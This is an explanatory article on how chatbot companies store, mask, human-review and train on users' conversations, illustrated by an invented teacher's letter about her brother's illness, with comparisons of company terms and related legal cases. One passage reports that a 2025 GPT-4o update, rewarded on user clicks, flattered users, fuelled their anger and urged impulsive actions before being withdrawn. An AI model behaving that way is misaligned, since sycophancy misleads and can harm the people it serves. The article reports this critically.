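# Using people's chatbot conversations to train AI models: consent, retention, ownership and the meaning of "improving model performance"

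## How a chatbot conversation becomes training data

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), store users' conversations. On most consumer accounts, they may also use those conversations to improve later versions of their models unless the user objects, which is called an opt-out system. Under an opt-in system, the company needs the user's agreement first. A conversation here means everything the user gives the chatbot, including text, files, images and speech, along with the chatbot's replies. Disputes about the practice concern consent, retention (how long a company keeps a conversation), who owns the material and who should profit from it.

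This section follows an invented conversation. Ruth teaches chemistry at the only secondary school in a small town. Her brother Martin has Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, and she asks ChatGPT to help her write a letter to the head teacher requesting Thursdays off so that she can take him to a clinic. She uploads a letter from the clinic to get the details right. The draft is stiff and slightly condescending, so she presses the thumbs-down button under it. A month later she turns off the setting that lets OpenAI train on her conversations, then deletes the chat.

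### Storage, and what a conversation contains

OpenAI first stores the text. According to its help pages, it keeps content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. Like most people, Ruth used an ordinary chat. She could have chosen a "temporary chat", which does not appear in her history and is not used for training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

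Storing the conversation does not change the model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and code that uses them to predict the next word. The weights stay fixed while Ruth types. The chatbot can refer back to Martin three messages later only because the software feeds the whole conversation into the model again each time. The company trains the model later, in a separate process that adjusts the weights and so changes the outputs for everyone. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model fills the gap more or less at random, and many small adjustments then make "right" or "around" more probable. OpenAI adds that models keep no copies of the sentences they train on. Training does not save the text itself, but the weights can still encode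 some passages closely enough for the model to reproduce them, a failure that researchers call memorisation.

Personalisation also leaves the model's weights unchanged. ChatGPT keeps notes about a user, which OpenAI calls memories, and draws on them in that user's later chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 per cent of them unilaterally. About 28 per cent contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52 per cent contained psychological insights about the user. Since 84 per cent were based directly on what the user had written, the memories are mostly faithful. Ruth's account may well now hold a memory that her brother has Huntington's disease.

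A web form would not have collected all this. A form has fixed fields, so a company that wants to drop dates of birth knows which column to delete. A search query is a few words long and seldom includes the reason for the search. People give a chatbot their reasons because they get better answers that way, and a request for Thursdays off makes no sense without one. So Ruth's conversation holds facts about Martin, the head teacher and, through the uploaded file, the clinic's staff, none of whom has any part in her account. It also reveals her own risk of carrying the gene for Huntington's disease, which she did not type. The disease almost always comes from a parent, so Martin's diagnosis puts her risk at about one in two.

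Real chatbot conversations can include personal information. The blog post *ChatGPT usage*, which summarises a Washington Post analysis of ChatGPT conversations, reports that they contained more than 550 distinct email addresses and 76 phone numbers. In one conversation, a man included names and locations when he asked for help with a letter persuading his ex-wife to let him see their children.

Companies take whole conversations because of the same dependence on context. Anthropic states that the data it may use to improve its models include the entire related conversation, along with any custom styles or preferences the user has set. It excludes raw content from connectors, such as the one that lets Claude search a user's Google Drive. If the user copies a paragraph from a Drive document into the chat, however, that paragraph may be included.

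### Selection

Ruth's conversation is eligible for training because her setting was on when she wrote it, but her thumbs-down would have made it eligible even if the setting had been off. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that people who have opted out can still give feedback, and that OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation attached to it. A thumbs-down looks like a complaint about one stiff draft, but it also lets OpenAI train on everything Ruth wrote about Martin in that conversation. If she had been using a business or education version of ChatGPT, OpenAI would by default have used none of it.

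OpenAI has not made public how it chooses among the eligible conversations. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives the company a score of zero for disclosing which usage data go into its models, with the entry "Not disclosed". Conversations with a thumbs-down are obvious candidates because, as OpenAI has observed, the button usually means that something went wrong.

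### Masking: how Privacy Filter works

Before people or training systems work with the text, OpenAI tries to remove its links to the user. This is called de-identification, and it may fall well short of making a text anonymous. OpenAI's August 2025 privacy overview describes separating conversations from accounts and filtering out identifying information, so that nothing in the training data points back to an account (OpenAI, 2025). The company built a tool, Privacy Filter, to filter the text itself. It released a public version in April 2026 and says it uses a specially adapted version in its own work.

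Privacy Filter is a small language model that OpenAI converted from writing text to labelling it. The process runs as follows.

1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model labels all the tokens in one pass. Each layer of the network compares a token with up to 128 tokens on either side, so words that come after a name count as much as words before it.
3. For each token the model scores 33 possible labels. There are eight categories of personal detail: private persons' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four versions, for a token that begins a detail, continues it, ends it or makes up the whole of it. The remaining label means "nothing to mask".
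4. A search procedure then picks the best sequence of labels for the whole text instead of the best label for each token. It rules out impossible sequences, such as an ending with no beginning, and so makes it less likely that half a phone number survives.
5. Other software replaces each labelled stretch with a placeholder, "private person" for instance.

The filter can be adjusted to catch more personal details, but it then also masks more harmless text. OpenAI trained it on public and synthetic text with the personal details labeled, and used a GPT-5-family model to add labels where the public data lacked them.

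The categories matter more for Ruth than the search procedure. Suppose she wrote, "I teach chemistry at the only secondary school in Kirkby. My brother Martin Hale has Huntington's disease and I need Thursdays off to take him to the clinic." OpenAI (2026) defines each label in the model card, the technical document that accompanies the release. By those definitions, the filter should mask "Martin Hale". It might also mask "Kirkby", since the address label covers a specific location associated with a private person. It would leave the illness, the occupation and the family tie because it has no labels for them.

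OpenAI deliberately designed the training policy to prioritize identifiers and often preserve context that has no strong link to a person. A letter about a brother's illness is of little use for improving such letters if the illness is removed. But the remaining text still describes a chemistry teacher at a town's only secondary school whose brother has a rare disease, and people who live there could identify her. The law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider noted when the tool came out that the context left after masking can still allow someone to identify a person or infer sensitive facts.

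The filter also misses some details that it should catch. OpenAI lists uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials, and people who appear mainly by title. Performance may drop outside English and the Latin alphabet, and short texts cause trouble because they offer little context. The filter recovered 98 per cent of the personal details in OpenAI's main benchmark, but far fewer in some harder tests. In one of those tests, a writer says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later as the value of "marigold". The filter missed the number more often as the distance between the two increased. If Ruth had written "I'll call my brother M. from here on", her letter would have posed a related problem. OpenAI advises extra caution with medical and human-resources text, and her letter is both. It also states that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation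 tool.

### Human review: Project Lily

People read some of the masked conversations. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, in some cases whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. He based this on leaked internal documents and prompts he had seen. OpenAI acknowledged to him that sensitive details can get past its filtering. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so a few hundred contractors can read only a tiny share of conversations, and a person is unlikely to read any given one.

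The reviewers do not see usernames. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that a summary of the user's memories appears above the prompt, and that in some cases it reveals earlier uses of the chatbot and the user's likely region. According to Tech Times UK, in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the summary also includes hobbies and background. This weakens the masking considerably. The filter may have removed "Kirkby" from Ruth's request, but if her memories mention the town or the school and that mention is not removed, the reviewer can still identify the town. Zannettou often found personal data or psychological insights in such memories, so the summary can reveal more than the prompt.

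Reviewers judge how well the chatbot answered. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer scores four drafts of Ruth's letter from one to seven. Tech Times UK reports that reviewers mark replies down for condescension, emojis, stock phrasing that they call "AI-speak", and sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement that the user's case does not deserve. The chatbot also must not pose as human, so it may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to…". Under the guidelines, a draft of Ruth's letter that opened with "I know what that's like" would lose marks, however kindly it read.

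Tech Times UK reports that reviewers flag only obvious inaccuracies, which suggests that other teams check facts. It puts their pay at more than $50 an hour and quotes a reviewer who called the work "very rote" and complained that the instructions keep changing and often contradict one another. If the instructions change from week to week, some of the difference between two ratings reflects when they were given rather than the replies themselves.

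Project Lily is separate from the teams that look for threats of violence or self-harm. OpenAI says people may access user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, respond to support requests or problems with the product, handle legal matters, and improve model performance. Only the last depends on the training setting. On the same page, OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed, but Ruth could not have asked for the letter without doing so.

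Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human readers, as it confirmed to 404 Media. Constantin reports that the company limits this to users who have the setting on and removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats.

### What the company can do with the conversation

Developers first pre-train a chatbot's model on enormous quantities of text, mostly from the public web and from data partners. They then shape how the model responds through post-training, which uses example answers, human ratings and automatic scores. The 2025 privacy overview places feedback from ChatGPT users in post-training, so Ruth's conversation would most likely be used at that stage. Companies can also use conversations without training the chatbot on them. The five uses differ in which weights change, if any.

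| Use | What Ruth's conversation supplies | Whose weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Her request, with a better letter attached | The chatbot's |
| Ratings | Her request and several replies, with scores | Those of a separate reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | Her request, to which the chatbot writes new replies | The chatbot's |
| Tests | Her request, put to each candidate model | None |
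| Safety filters | Text with a label such as "harmful" or "harmless" | The filter's |

The simplest method is training on example answers, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. They show the model a request together with an ideal response, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the ideal responses as written by humans or existing models. Ruth's request could be used this way, but only once someone had written a good letter to replace the stiff draft she rejected.

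Ratings need an intermediate step, because no company can pay people to score every reply a model produces in training. It therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores. A reward model takes in a request and a reply and gives out a number, r. In the standard method it learns from pairs of replies, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

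If the reward model scores reply A at 2 and reply B at 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. When people's choices differ from that, training adjusts the reward model's weights, but not yet the chatbot's, to bring the predicted rate closer to the actual one. Ranking four replies produces six such pairs, so it supplies far more comparisons than judging two.

The chatbot changes in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a request, the reward signals score them, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and it notes that how these signals are weighted shapes the model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply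 scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for a tenth of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.63. If it counts for four tenths, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.60.

Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced on its developer forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* also attributes the fault to overtraining on users' clicks. A few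 days later, OpenAI gave a fuller and more cautious account, in which the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each may have contributed, with user feedback "likely amplifying the shift". Even on this account, clicks like Ruth's helped to change how the chatbot treated everybody. Project Lily's reviewers now mark replies down for sycophancy, which user approval can reward, so the two sources of human judgement partly conflict.

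A company can use conversations to test models as well as to train them. It can put Ruth's request into a fixed set, run every candidate model on the set and compare the results. This changes no weights, but the results help the company decide which candidate to release. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a statement Google gave to The Guardian that its raters' scores help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The word "directly" matters because engineers can use measurements to decide what to change even when nobody feeds the scores into training. OpenAI tells business developers who volunteer their data that it will use the data to measure model quality and to inform both evaluation and training.

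It is not clear whether Project Lily is used for training or evaluation. Cox describes contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, while Tech Times UK describes the programme as evaluation. The same score can be used for either purpose, so a reviewer's high score for one of Ruth's drafts might help train a reward model or appear in a report on a candidate model.

Safety filters are separate models that flag abuse, such as requests for help with violence. Training one on conversations changes the filter's weights, not the chatbot's. OpenAI says it may send selected portions of content to service providers for safety purposes and for data annotation, which means attaching labels of this sort. Switching off the training setting does not stop the company from investigating abuse.

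By the time Ruth opts out, her conversation about Martin is a month old. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after an opt-out, but that promise does not cover older ones like hers. Deleting the chat goes further, because OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. The last exception covers the copy that went through the steps above. If OpenAI has already trained a model on the conversation, deleting the chat does not undo the changes to the model's weights.

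### Three legal terms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supplies much of the vocabulary for this debate. It defines *personal data* as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The definition does not require a name, so Ruth's masked letter may still qualify. Martin's diagnosis is personal data about Martin, no matter who typed it, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data.

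The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it has most of the duties. OpenAI is the controller for a consumer's ChatGPT conversation, while a contractor who reads prompts on its instructions is not. The EU's Court of Justice relied on this distinction in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and an EU banking authority. Constantin explains that, under the ruling, a controller's duty to inform people arises when it collects their data, and judges assess that duty from the controller's point of view. The duty therefore doesn't depend on whether a reviewer could work out who Ruth is.

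A *legal basis* is a ground on which the GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data. One is consent, and another is legitimate interests, which needs no consent but requires the company to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for the personal information in its training data. Ruth's consent would not have covered the whole conversation anyway, because consent has to come from the person the data describe, and Martin has no account through which anyone could ask him.

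## What company terms say, and what "improve model performance" can mean

Ruth turned off a setting that OpenAI labels "Improve the model for everyone". *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the text under the label, in which OpenAI asks the user to allow training. Elsewhere, OpenAI uses the phrase "improve model performance" as the title of its page explaining training and as one of its four reasons for letting staff and contractors open a user's content.

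Companies can use conversations to improve a model without training it on them, and they also want conversations for reasons that have little to do with performance. OpenAI could use Ruth's letter to train its general model, test a model, build an abuse filter, add to ChatGPT's notes about Ruth, or design a new product. Whether her setting stops each of these uses depends on the wording, which varies from one OpenAI page to another. In Europe the wording also matters legally, because the GDPR bars a company from collecting data for one purpose and reusing it for an incompatible one, a rule called purpose limitation. The more vaguely a company states its purpose, the harder it is to show that a later use is incompatible with it.

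### Five possible meanings

OpenAI's wording best supports the first of these uses, training the general model. Under the title, OpenAI states that it may use consumers' content to train its models, and gives the example of ChatGPT improving through further training on conversations. It lists the benefits as accuracy, general capabilities, safety, and skill at "solving your specific problems". OpenAI credited these benefits to users who share their content with the company in a version dated March 2026, and to users who allow training in the help-centre version. If "improve model performance" means only this, Ruth's opt-out covers her new conversations unless she gives feedback on them.

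"Improve model performance" can also cover evaluation, because testing models on requests like Ruth's helps the company release the better of two models. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, which is addressed to business developers, lists finding usage patterns and measuring quality alongside training as part of improvement.

It is harder to tell whether Ruth's opt-out stops OpenAI from using her conversations for evaluation. On its page about model performance, OpenAI promises only that it will not *train* on new conversations after an opt-out, which would still allow it to put them in a test set. Its list of reasons for human access is stricter. The entry for model performance includes the words "unless you have opted out", so staff and contractors could not open Ruth's later conversations to grade the replies. But software can send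 her request to each candidate model and have another model score the replies, without a human reading them.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) can be read either way on whether opting out of training also covers tests. It describes the setting as a choice about whether OpenAI can use content to "improve and train" its models, which suggests that an opt-out covers tests as well. But the setting does not govern a separate purpose, to "provide, analyse, and maintain" the services, which includes analytics and measurement of reliability and safety. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user for running and analysing the service where that is necessary, and on legitimate interests for improving it. Europeans have a right to object to uses based on legitimate interests, but the policy gives no such right for uses based on a contract. If OpenAI classed a quality check on Ruth's letter as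 maintenance, she could not use the setting or the right to object to stop it. The phrase "improve and train" makes it more natural to read the opt-out as covering tests of new models, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the policy.

Opting out of training stops some safety uses of conversations but not others. OpenAI lists safety among the things that training on conversations improves, and an opt-out stops that training. But its European policy treats preventing fraud and misuse as a separate purpose, for which OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms. If Ruth had written that Martin sometimes talks of ending his life, a filter could flag the passage whatever her setting. It is less clear whether OpenAI could then train the filter on that passage. A filter is a model, so a promise not to train "our models" would rule this out if read literally.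 But retraining filters is also an obvious way to prevent misuse, and OpenAI does not explain on either page which description takes priority.

Personalisation is a poor reading of "improve model performance", although "your specific problems" could suggest that the model learns about Ruth herself. OpenAI treats personalisation as a separate purpose in its European policy and gives memory its own settings, so turning off training does not remove any note about Martin's illness from memory. Training and memory are also separate in temporary chats. OpenAI does not train on these chats or create memories from them, but a personalised temporary chat can draw on existing memories. If Ruth saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and her training setting applies to it.

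Improving "model performance" would also be an odd description of building new products. If OpenAI studied carers' letters to design a paid service for families with inherited diseases, its models might not improve at all. The terms of use permit such work, since OpenAI reserves the right to use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. The rules on human access are narrower. None of the four reasons for access mentions product design, so a designer who wanted to read Ruth's letter would have to argue that the new product improved a model. Bulk analysis is easier to justify, since OpenAI also reserves the right to use de-identified information to add features and to share it with third parties to help improve its services.

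### What OpenAI's opt-out leaves in place

Feedback is the exception that Ruth is most likely to meet, since a thumbs-down still lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation. The company explains this in the help-centre version of the page on model performance, but the version dated March 2026 omits it. Under the European policy, OpenAI uses content for training if the setting is on "or if you provide feedback". In OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, users agree that the company may use feedback about its services to develop and improve them without paying for it.

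OpenAI's ordinary training opt-out covers the tasks that a user gives Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI has a separate control for training on "full environments". Neither the ChatGPT settings nor the company's privacy portal changes that control, so a programmer who has refused training in ChatGPT would have to check the Codex settings as well. This matters because a coding agent works inside a project, where the surrounding files can hold far more than the programmer typed.

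Organisations get a broader exclusion by default. OpenAI does not use content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or from its API (the interface through which developers build on its models), to improve its models unless the organisation chooses to share it. Its business agreement also promises by default not to use customers' content "to develop or improve the Services". The limit that applies to Ruth covers only training, while the limit for a business covers improvement of any kind. If she had written her letter in an Edu workspace run by the school, it would not have mattered whether a test set counts as training.

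The feedback rule is also gentler for developers. Once an organisation's owner switches on feedback in OpenAI's developer dashboard, users who give a thumbs-down can choose to share the conversation up to that point, along with any files. OpenAI requires the organisation to confirm that it has permission to share the data. In return for sharing, some organisations get free use of up to a million tokens a day on a group of larger models and ten million on smaller ones, with lower limits for customers in lower usage tiers.

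### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Anthropic once explicitly distinguished improving its services from training its models. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) allowed the company to use conversations to improve its services and develop other products. In the next sentence, the company promised not to train its models on them, with two exceptions. The two sentences make sense together only if a company can use conversations to improve its services without training on them.

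The exceptions were feedback and conversations that Anthropic had flagged for safety review. *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (Axios, 2024) describes the same arrangement. Anthropic automatically scanned prompts and replies to enforce its rules, and could use the flagged ones to improve abuse detection but not its models. Under these terms, Ruth's letter would have stayed out of training if she had typed it into Claude without giving feedback.

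On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced a new rule on using conversations to train its models. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as a choice for users of the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they use Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, through these plans. The change did not apply to its business, government and education products or the API. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would see a pop-up. Anthropic promised better detection of harmful content, with fewer false alarms, and future models with stronger coding, analysis and reasoning. The rule covered only new or resumed conversations. Allowing training also extended retention from 30 days to five years.

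MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that existing users had until 28 September to make a selection. The change log in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) shows that the company later moved the deadline to 8 October. After that date, users who had not made a selection could not continue using Claude.

Anthropic's help pages refer to conversations that users "choose to allow" it to use. Wheeler, of the monitoring project Open Terms Archive, describes the new system as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Wheeler bases this description on the privacy policy, under which Anthropic may train on conversations unless the user disables the setting. Wheeler is right about the legal permission. Anthropic's description also has some basis, because the company required existing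 users to make a selection. How much that selection shows about their wishes depends on the design of the pop-up.

Both exceptions still apply after a user opts out, and Anthropic words them more broadly in its privacy policy than in its help pages. Anthropic explains in *Is my data used for model training?* that it may use flagged conversations to enforce its usage policy, including by training models for its safety team. The privacy policy adds AI safety research, according to the text held by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic also writes there that it "will" use flagged and explicitly reported conversations for model improvement after an opt-out, where a company would usually write "may". It separates flagged text from the user's ID before training safety models on it, but keeps the right to reconnect the two to enforce its rules. If Ruth had opted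 out and then written to Claude about Martin's talk of ending his life, the passage could still have been flagged and used in that training.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's policy let users opt out of the use of their conversations "to train our models and improve our Services". The matching sentence in the July version covers use "to train and improve Anthropic AI models". The January wording could be read to mean that opting out also stopped Anthropic from using conversations to improve its services generally, while the July wording covers only models. Both versions also list a purpose of improving the services and conducting research "excluding model training", for which Anthropic relies on legitimate interests.

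An opted-out user's conversation can still help Anthropic decide what to build. If many teachers asked Claude for letters to their employers, the company could notice the pattern and add a letter-writing feature without training on those conversations. European users could object to this, but they would have to make a request instead of using the training setting. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic tells users that it uses their data "solely to make Claude better for everyone". But the consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, also let Anthropic use conversations to develop other products and services, and the opt-out applies to training.

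Anthropic revised the policy again in September 2026. ConductAtlas reports that the change mainly concerned disclosures to users in South Korea, and the opt-out and both exceptions remain.

### Six companies compared

King and colleagues, at Stanford University, studied the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates account for nearly 90 per cent of the American market. They began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to collect the notices shown to users. This gave them 28 documents. Team members coded the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second member checked each person's work. They did not use language models for the coding because they considered them unreliable.

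Their headline finding is that all six companies appear to train on users' conversations by default. The evidence is fairly direct for all but Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention the subject. The researchers relied instead on a notice in the interface of its chatbot, Nova, in which Amazon told users that it might review and retain their interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". They read this as training, which is the most likely meaning, but Amazon could have written the same notice if it used conversations only in tests. In their summary table, they list Amazon's practice as "Not Specified", which is more cautious than their headline finding.

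The text and tables differ on other points too. The text says the researchers found no clear way to opt out at Google or Meta, but the table lists an opt-out mechanism for Google. Both could be right if Google offered a setting but explained it badly. The text also says Amazon allows users aged 13 and over, while the table says it does not. A footnote mistakenly describes Anthropic's change as a move from opt-out to opt-in, though the body of the paper correctly describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

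The paper's text lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI as companies that may train on uploaded files, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as companies that may train on images. But its second table marks OpenAI's position on both as unspecified and records that Google does not train on images. OpenAI's current help pages settle its own position, listing images and files among the content it may use, depending on a user's settings. That permission therefore covers the clinic's letter that Ruth uploaded.

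The study is most useful for its details on how the companies differ, which are not apparent from the headline. Microsoft excluded uploaded files and did not train on the conversations of signed-in users under 18. It was also the only company whose policies described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from conversations before training. But it did train on data from its search engine, its news site and people's interactions with ads. Meta used posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not private messages. Google trained on the conversations of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in.

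The table below updates the study's findings on OpenAI and Anthropic using their 2026 terms. The other four rows show what King and colleagues found in May 2025, and those companies may have changed their terms since.

| Company and date | Training on consumer conversations | Ways to stop it, and what remains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | A setting or the privacy portal; feedback can still bring in a whole conversation, and Codex environments have a separate control |
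| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | An account setting; feedback and safety flags still apply |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | Yes, apart from uploaded files and signed-in users under 18 | An opt-out |
| Google, May 2025 | Yes, with an opt-in for users aged 13 to 18 | An opt-out in the study's table, but no clear route in its text |
| Meta, May 2025 | Yes, along with posts and photos from its other products | No clear route |
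| Amazon, May 2025 | Probably, judging by a notice about improving AI models | Not specified |

King and colleagues also criticise the companies for spreading this information across several documents. They needed six to establish OpenAI's practices: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four pages of questions and answers. They argue that the main policy should contain every important fact, and point out that companies usually email customers about substantial changes to that policy but not about changes to the smaller pages. Ruth would face the same difficulty in 2026, because the feedback exception, the Codex control and the list of reasons for human access are on help pages that she would have to know existed before she could look for them.

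### Disputes over similar wording: Zoom and Slack

Two workplace services have had to explain what they meant by similar phrases. In March 2023 the video-meeting company Zoom gave itself a broad licence over customers' content, for purposes including machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing and the improvement of its services. Few people noticed until August, when the technology site Stack Diary reported on the clause. Customers feared that Zoom would train models on their meetings, including medical appointments and confidential business calls.

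Zoom changed the terms twice within a week. On 7 August it added a promise not to train its AI models on customers' audio, video or chat without consent. This raised the question of whose consent counted, because the person who ran the account could switch on Zoom's AI features, while others in the meeting saw a notice and could leave. A patient whose doctor had agreed would have had little real choice. On 11 August Zoom removed the exception for consent and said it would not use audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or similar content to train its own models or anyone else's.

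Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, faced a similar dispute in May 2024. Its privacy principles allowed it to analyse customers' messages and files to develop "AI/ML models" unless the workspace owner opted the organisation out by email. Individual employees could not opt out. Many readers assumed that Slack was training a chatbot on private messages. Slack replied that the models ranked search results and recommended channels and emoji. Its generative features ran on other companies' language models, which it did not allow to learn from customers' messages.

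Slack then rewrote the principles to specify non-generative models and to state that it did not develop language models with customers' data. It kept the default and the opt-out by email. The clarification was still useful, because "model" covers systems with very different risks. A language model that has memorised a colleague's message might reproduce it for a stranger, which a system that can only suggest an emoji cannot do. Anyone who reads "improve our models" in a company's terms has the same reason to ask which models are included.

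Zoom gave up a use of customer data that its terms had allowed, while Slack kept its use and described it more accurately. Neither dispute established that the company had trained a generative model on private conversations. Both show that customers read a broad permission as a description of what the company already does, and that a company can narrow its wording within days when enough customers complain.

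### The right to improve, under California's wiretap law

In US courts, a company's right to use conversations to improve its own AI can help decide whether it has listened to them illegally. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, forbids outsiders to read or learn the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent. People can sue for $5,000 per violation. A party to a conversation cannot wiretap it, so the law does not easily apply to Ruth's exchange with ChatGPT, where OpenAI is the other party. The harder cases arise when a business uses another company's AI on its telephone line or website.

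Suppose Ruth calls a clinic to move an appointment, and a vendor's software transcribes the call and suggests answers to the receptionist. The vendor needs Ruth's consent if it is an outsider, but it counts as part of the clinic if its software is simply the clinic's tool, like a tape recorder. Federal judges in California have disagreed about how to tell the difference. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the court treated a software vendor as an extension of its client because no one alleged that the vendor had used the recordings for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge held that a vendor's capability to use the communications for its own purposes was enough to make it an outsider, whether or not it did so.

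*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied the capability test to AI. Callers to companies including Verizon and Hulu sued Google over its call-centre software, which transcribes conversations and assists human agents. They alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its own AI models. Google replied that, under its terms, it did not train on its customers' data without their permission. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in February. She concluded that the complaint plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls this way, and that the law did not require the callers to allege that it had done so.

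*Taylor v. ConverseNow*, decided that August, involved an AI assistant that took telephone orders for Domino's Pizza. The plaintiff gave the assistant a name, address and card details, believing the call was with the restaurant. Judge Susan Illston allowed wiretap claims to proceed. The complaint alleged that ConverseNow used callers' data to improve its own products as well as to pass on the restaurant's orders.

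Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the facts in the complaint are true, and neither found that a vendor had broken the law. Callers' consent could still defeat such a claim, for example if a recorded message had told them an outside company was listening. A judge who followed *Graham* would also want an allegation that the vendor had actually used the recordings.

Under the capability test, a permission to "improve" nonetheless matters even if the vendor never uses it. A vendor that has never trained on a call can lose the defence that it was only a tool if its terms reserve the right to do so. A promise not to train unless the customer agrees may not be enough to keep that defence either. Google's terms made such a promise, and OpenAI's business terms have much the same structure. If the clinic's software ran on such terms, the vendor would be better placed than one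 that kept a general right to improve its services. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, though, Ruth could still argue that the vendor needed only the clinic's agreement to train on her call.

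## The case for using conversations by default with a right to opt out

OpenAI and Anthropic both train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, and both say this benefits users as well as themselves. European regulators accept part of this argument. They think a company may sometimes use conversations without asking first if it has a good reason, limits the harm and lets people refuse. Using an ordinary coding question meets that standard fairly easily, but using Ruth's letter about Martin is much harder to justify.

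### Why the companies want a default

A company's own tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. To find the fault Ruth noticed, a tester would have had to imagine a carer writing to a head teacher, and the tone that would grate on her. Similarly, the sycophantic update of April 2025 passed OpenAI's checks, and its faults became obvious only in real use. OpenAI has used this reasoning since ChatGPT's launch. According to a judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, the company described the first public version as a research preview meant to gather feedback from a diverse group of users.

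However, a company only has to examine conversations to notice a fault. This argument therefore supports using conversations for evaluation more directly than for training. The case for training also depends on the claim that examples of a fault help to correct it.

The companies also argue that everyone shares the benefit. Anthropic tells users that taking part leads to "better models for all users", including those who refuse. One person's conversations make almost no difference, so a user thinking only of personal gain has little reason to volunteer, and if everyone waits for others to do so, nobody gets the better model. Using conversations by default avoids that problem. The company profits from the improvement too, and the strength of the argument depends on how much conversations improve models.

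Companies also argue that training on real conversations makes safety filters more accurate. A filter trained on few of them may miss a scam, or may flag Ruth for writing that Martin sometimes talks of ending his life. Harmless messages that resemble harmful ones are hard to invent convincingly, so real ones are valuable. But using conversations by default matters less for safety than the companies suggest, because a scammer can opt out as easily as anyone else, and Anthropic keeps the right to train safety models on flagged conversations even after an opt-out.

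#### The skewed-sample argument

Supporters of the default say that if companies trained only on the conversations of people who agreed first, the pool would be small and unrepresentative. Size is the less serious problem, because even if only 5 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million users agreed, OpenAI would have conversations from 45 million people. But those people may use the chatbot differently from everyone else.

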